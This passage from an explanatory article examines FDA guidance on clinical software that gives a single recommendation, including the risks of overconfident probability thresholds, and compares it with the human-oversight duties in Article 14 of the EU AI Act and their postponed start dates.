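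| Does the same but predicts events in the next 24 hours | Regulated, because it fails the fourth criterion |

A risk score is an odd fit for a policy about cases with only one appropriate option, because it is an estimate rather than a choice between actions. Still, the change removes much of the legal reason for leaving probabilities off a list.

The 24-hour example also gives some idea of what counts as time-critical. In the 2022 webinar, a questioner from Duke pointed out that developers could lengthen a prediction window until the decision no longer seemed urgent, and asked for a cutoff in hours or days. The FDA declined to give one because the answer depends on the condition and the setting. The 2026 guidance moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth, but the National Law Review noted that one passage still placed it under the third. The FDA reissued the document with a correction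 on 29 January.

The distinction can still depend on phrasing, even when a doctor would learn much the same thing either way. In 2022 the FDA classed software as a device if it picked a specific approved chemotherapy drug from a patient's diagnosis and biopsy results. Faruq and Deoras list a program as exempt if it uses the same information to identify a patient as belonging to the group for which such a drug is approved.

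### Who decides that there is only one option?

Covington points out that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate", and the National Law Review adds that the guidance does not explain how the agency will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. In practice, the developer will set a rule for when to show alternatives, and the software will apply it to each patient before the doctor sees the result.

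This is risky if the software is overconfident. Suppose a developer has it show a single answer whenever it gives that answer a probability of at least 90%. In Sánchez's test, GPT-5.6-sol gave every answer, right or wrong, a probability of at least 90%, so under this rule it would never have shown an alternative.

Leaving out an improbable diagnosis can be unsafe even when the probabilities are accurate. Suppose software reads a radiologist's report and correctly gives a benign cause 92%, cancer 6% and everything else 2%. The software might show only "benign" because cancer is improbable. But 6% is above the 5% threshold from the scan example, so this patient should have a biopsy. If the FDA applies "clinically appropriate" to actions and counts the harm of a missed disease, it could be a good test, because both a benign diagnosis and a biopsy would then be worth showing. "Highly improbable"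 is a weaker test because it doesn't account for that harm.

Letting a list shrink to one item can be sensible, as it was in the experiments by Cresswell and colleagues, who set the length of their lists using cases with known answers and told people how often the lists contained the truth. The FDA's policy, by contrast, requires no particular success rate for single answers. A developer could still report one in the test results that the fourth criterion already calls for. This rate should cover only the cases in which the software showed one answer, since an average over all cases could hide frequent errors in those cases.

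### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't distinguish between systems that give a list and systems that give a single answer. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and policing, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system supplies information or recommendations for a human decision.

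A provider could try to meet these duties with a single answer, a ranked list or evidence without a recommendation. This flexibility suits the mixed evidence on formats better than the FDA's 2022 rule did, and it gives providers no reason to invent a second option. However, a provider might do little more than warn overseers about automation bias, and knowing about the bias may not change how they act. A warning did not stop people in the fault-tree experiment from neglecting the missing branches. A test showing that overseers reject the system's wrong answers would be better evidence that they can oversee it.

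For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. The second check helps less if both people rely on the same resemblance, as happened in Robert Williams's case.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and a year later for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).
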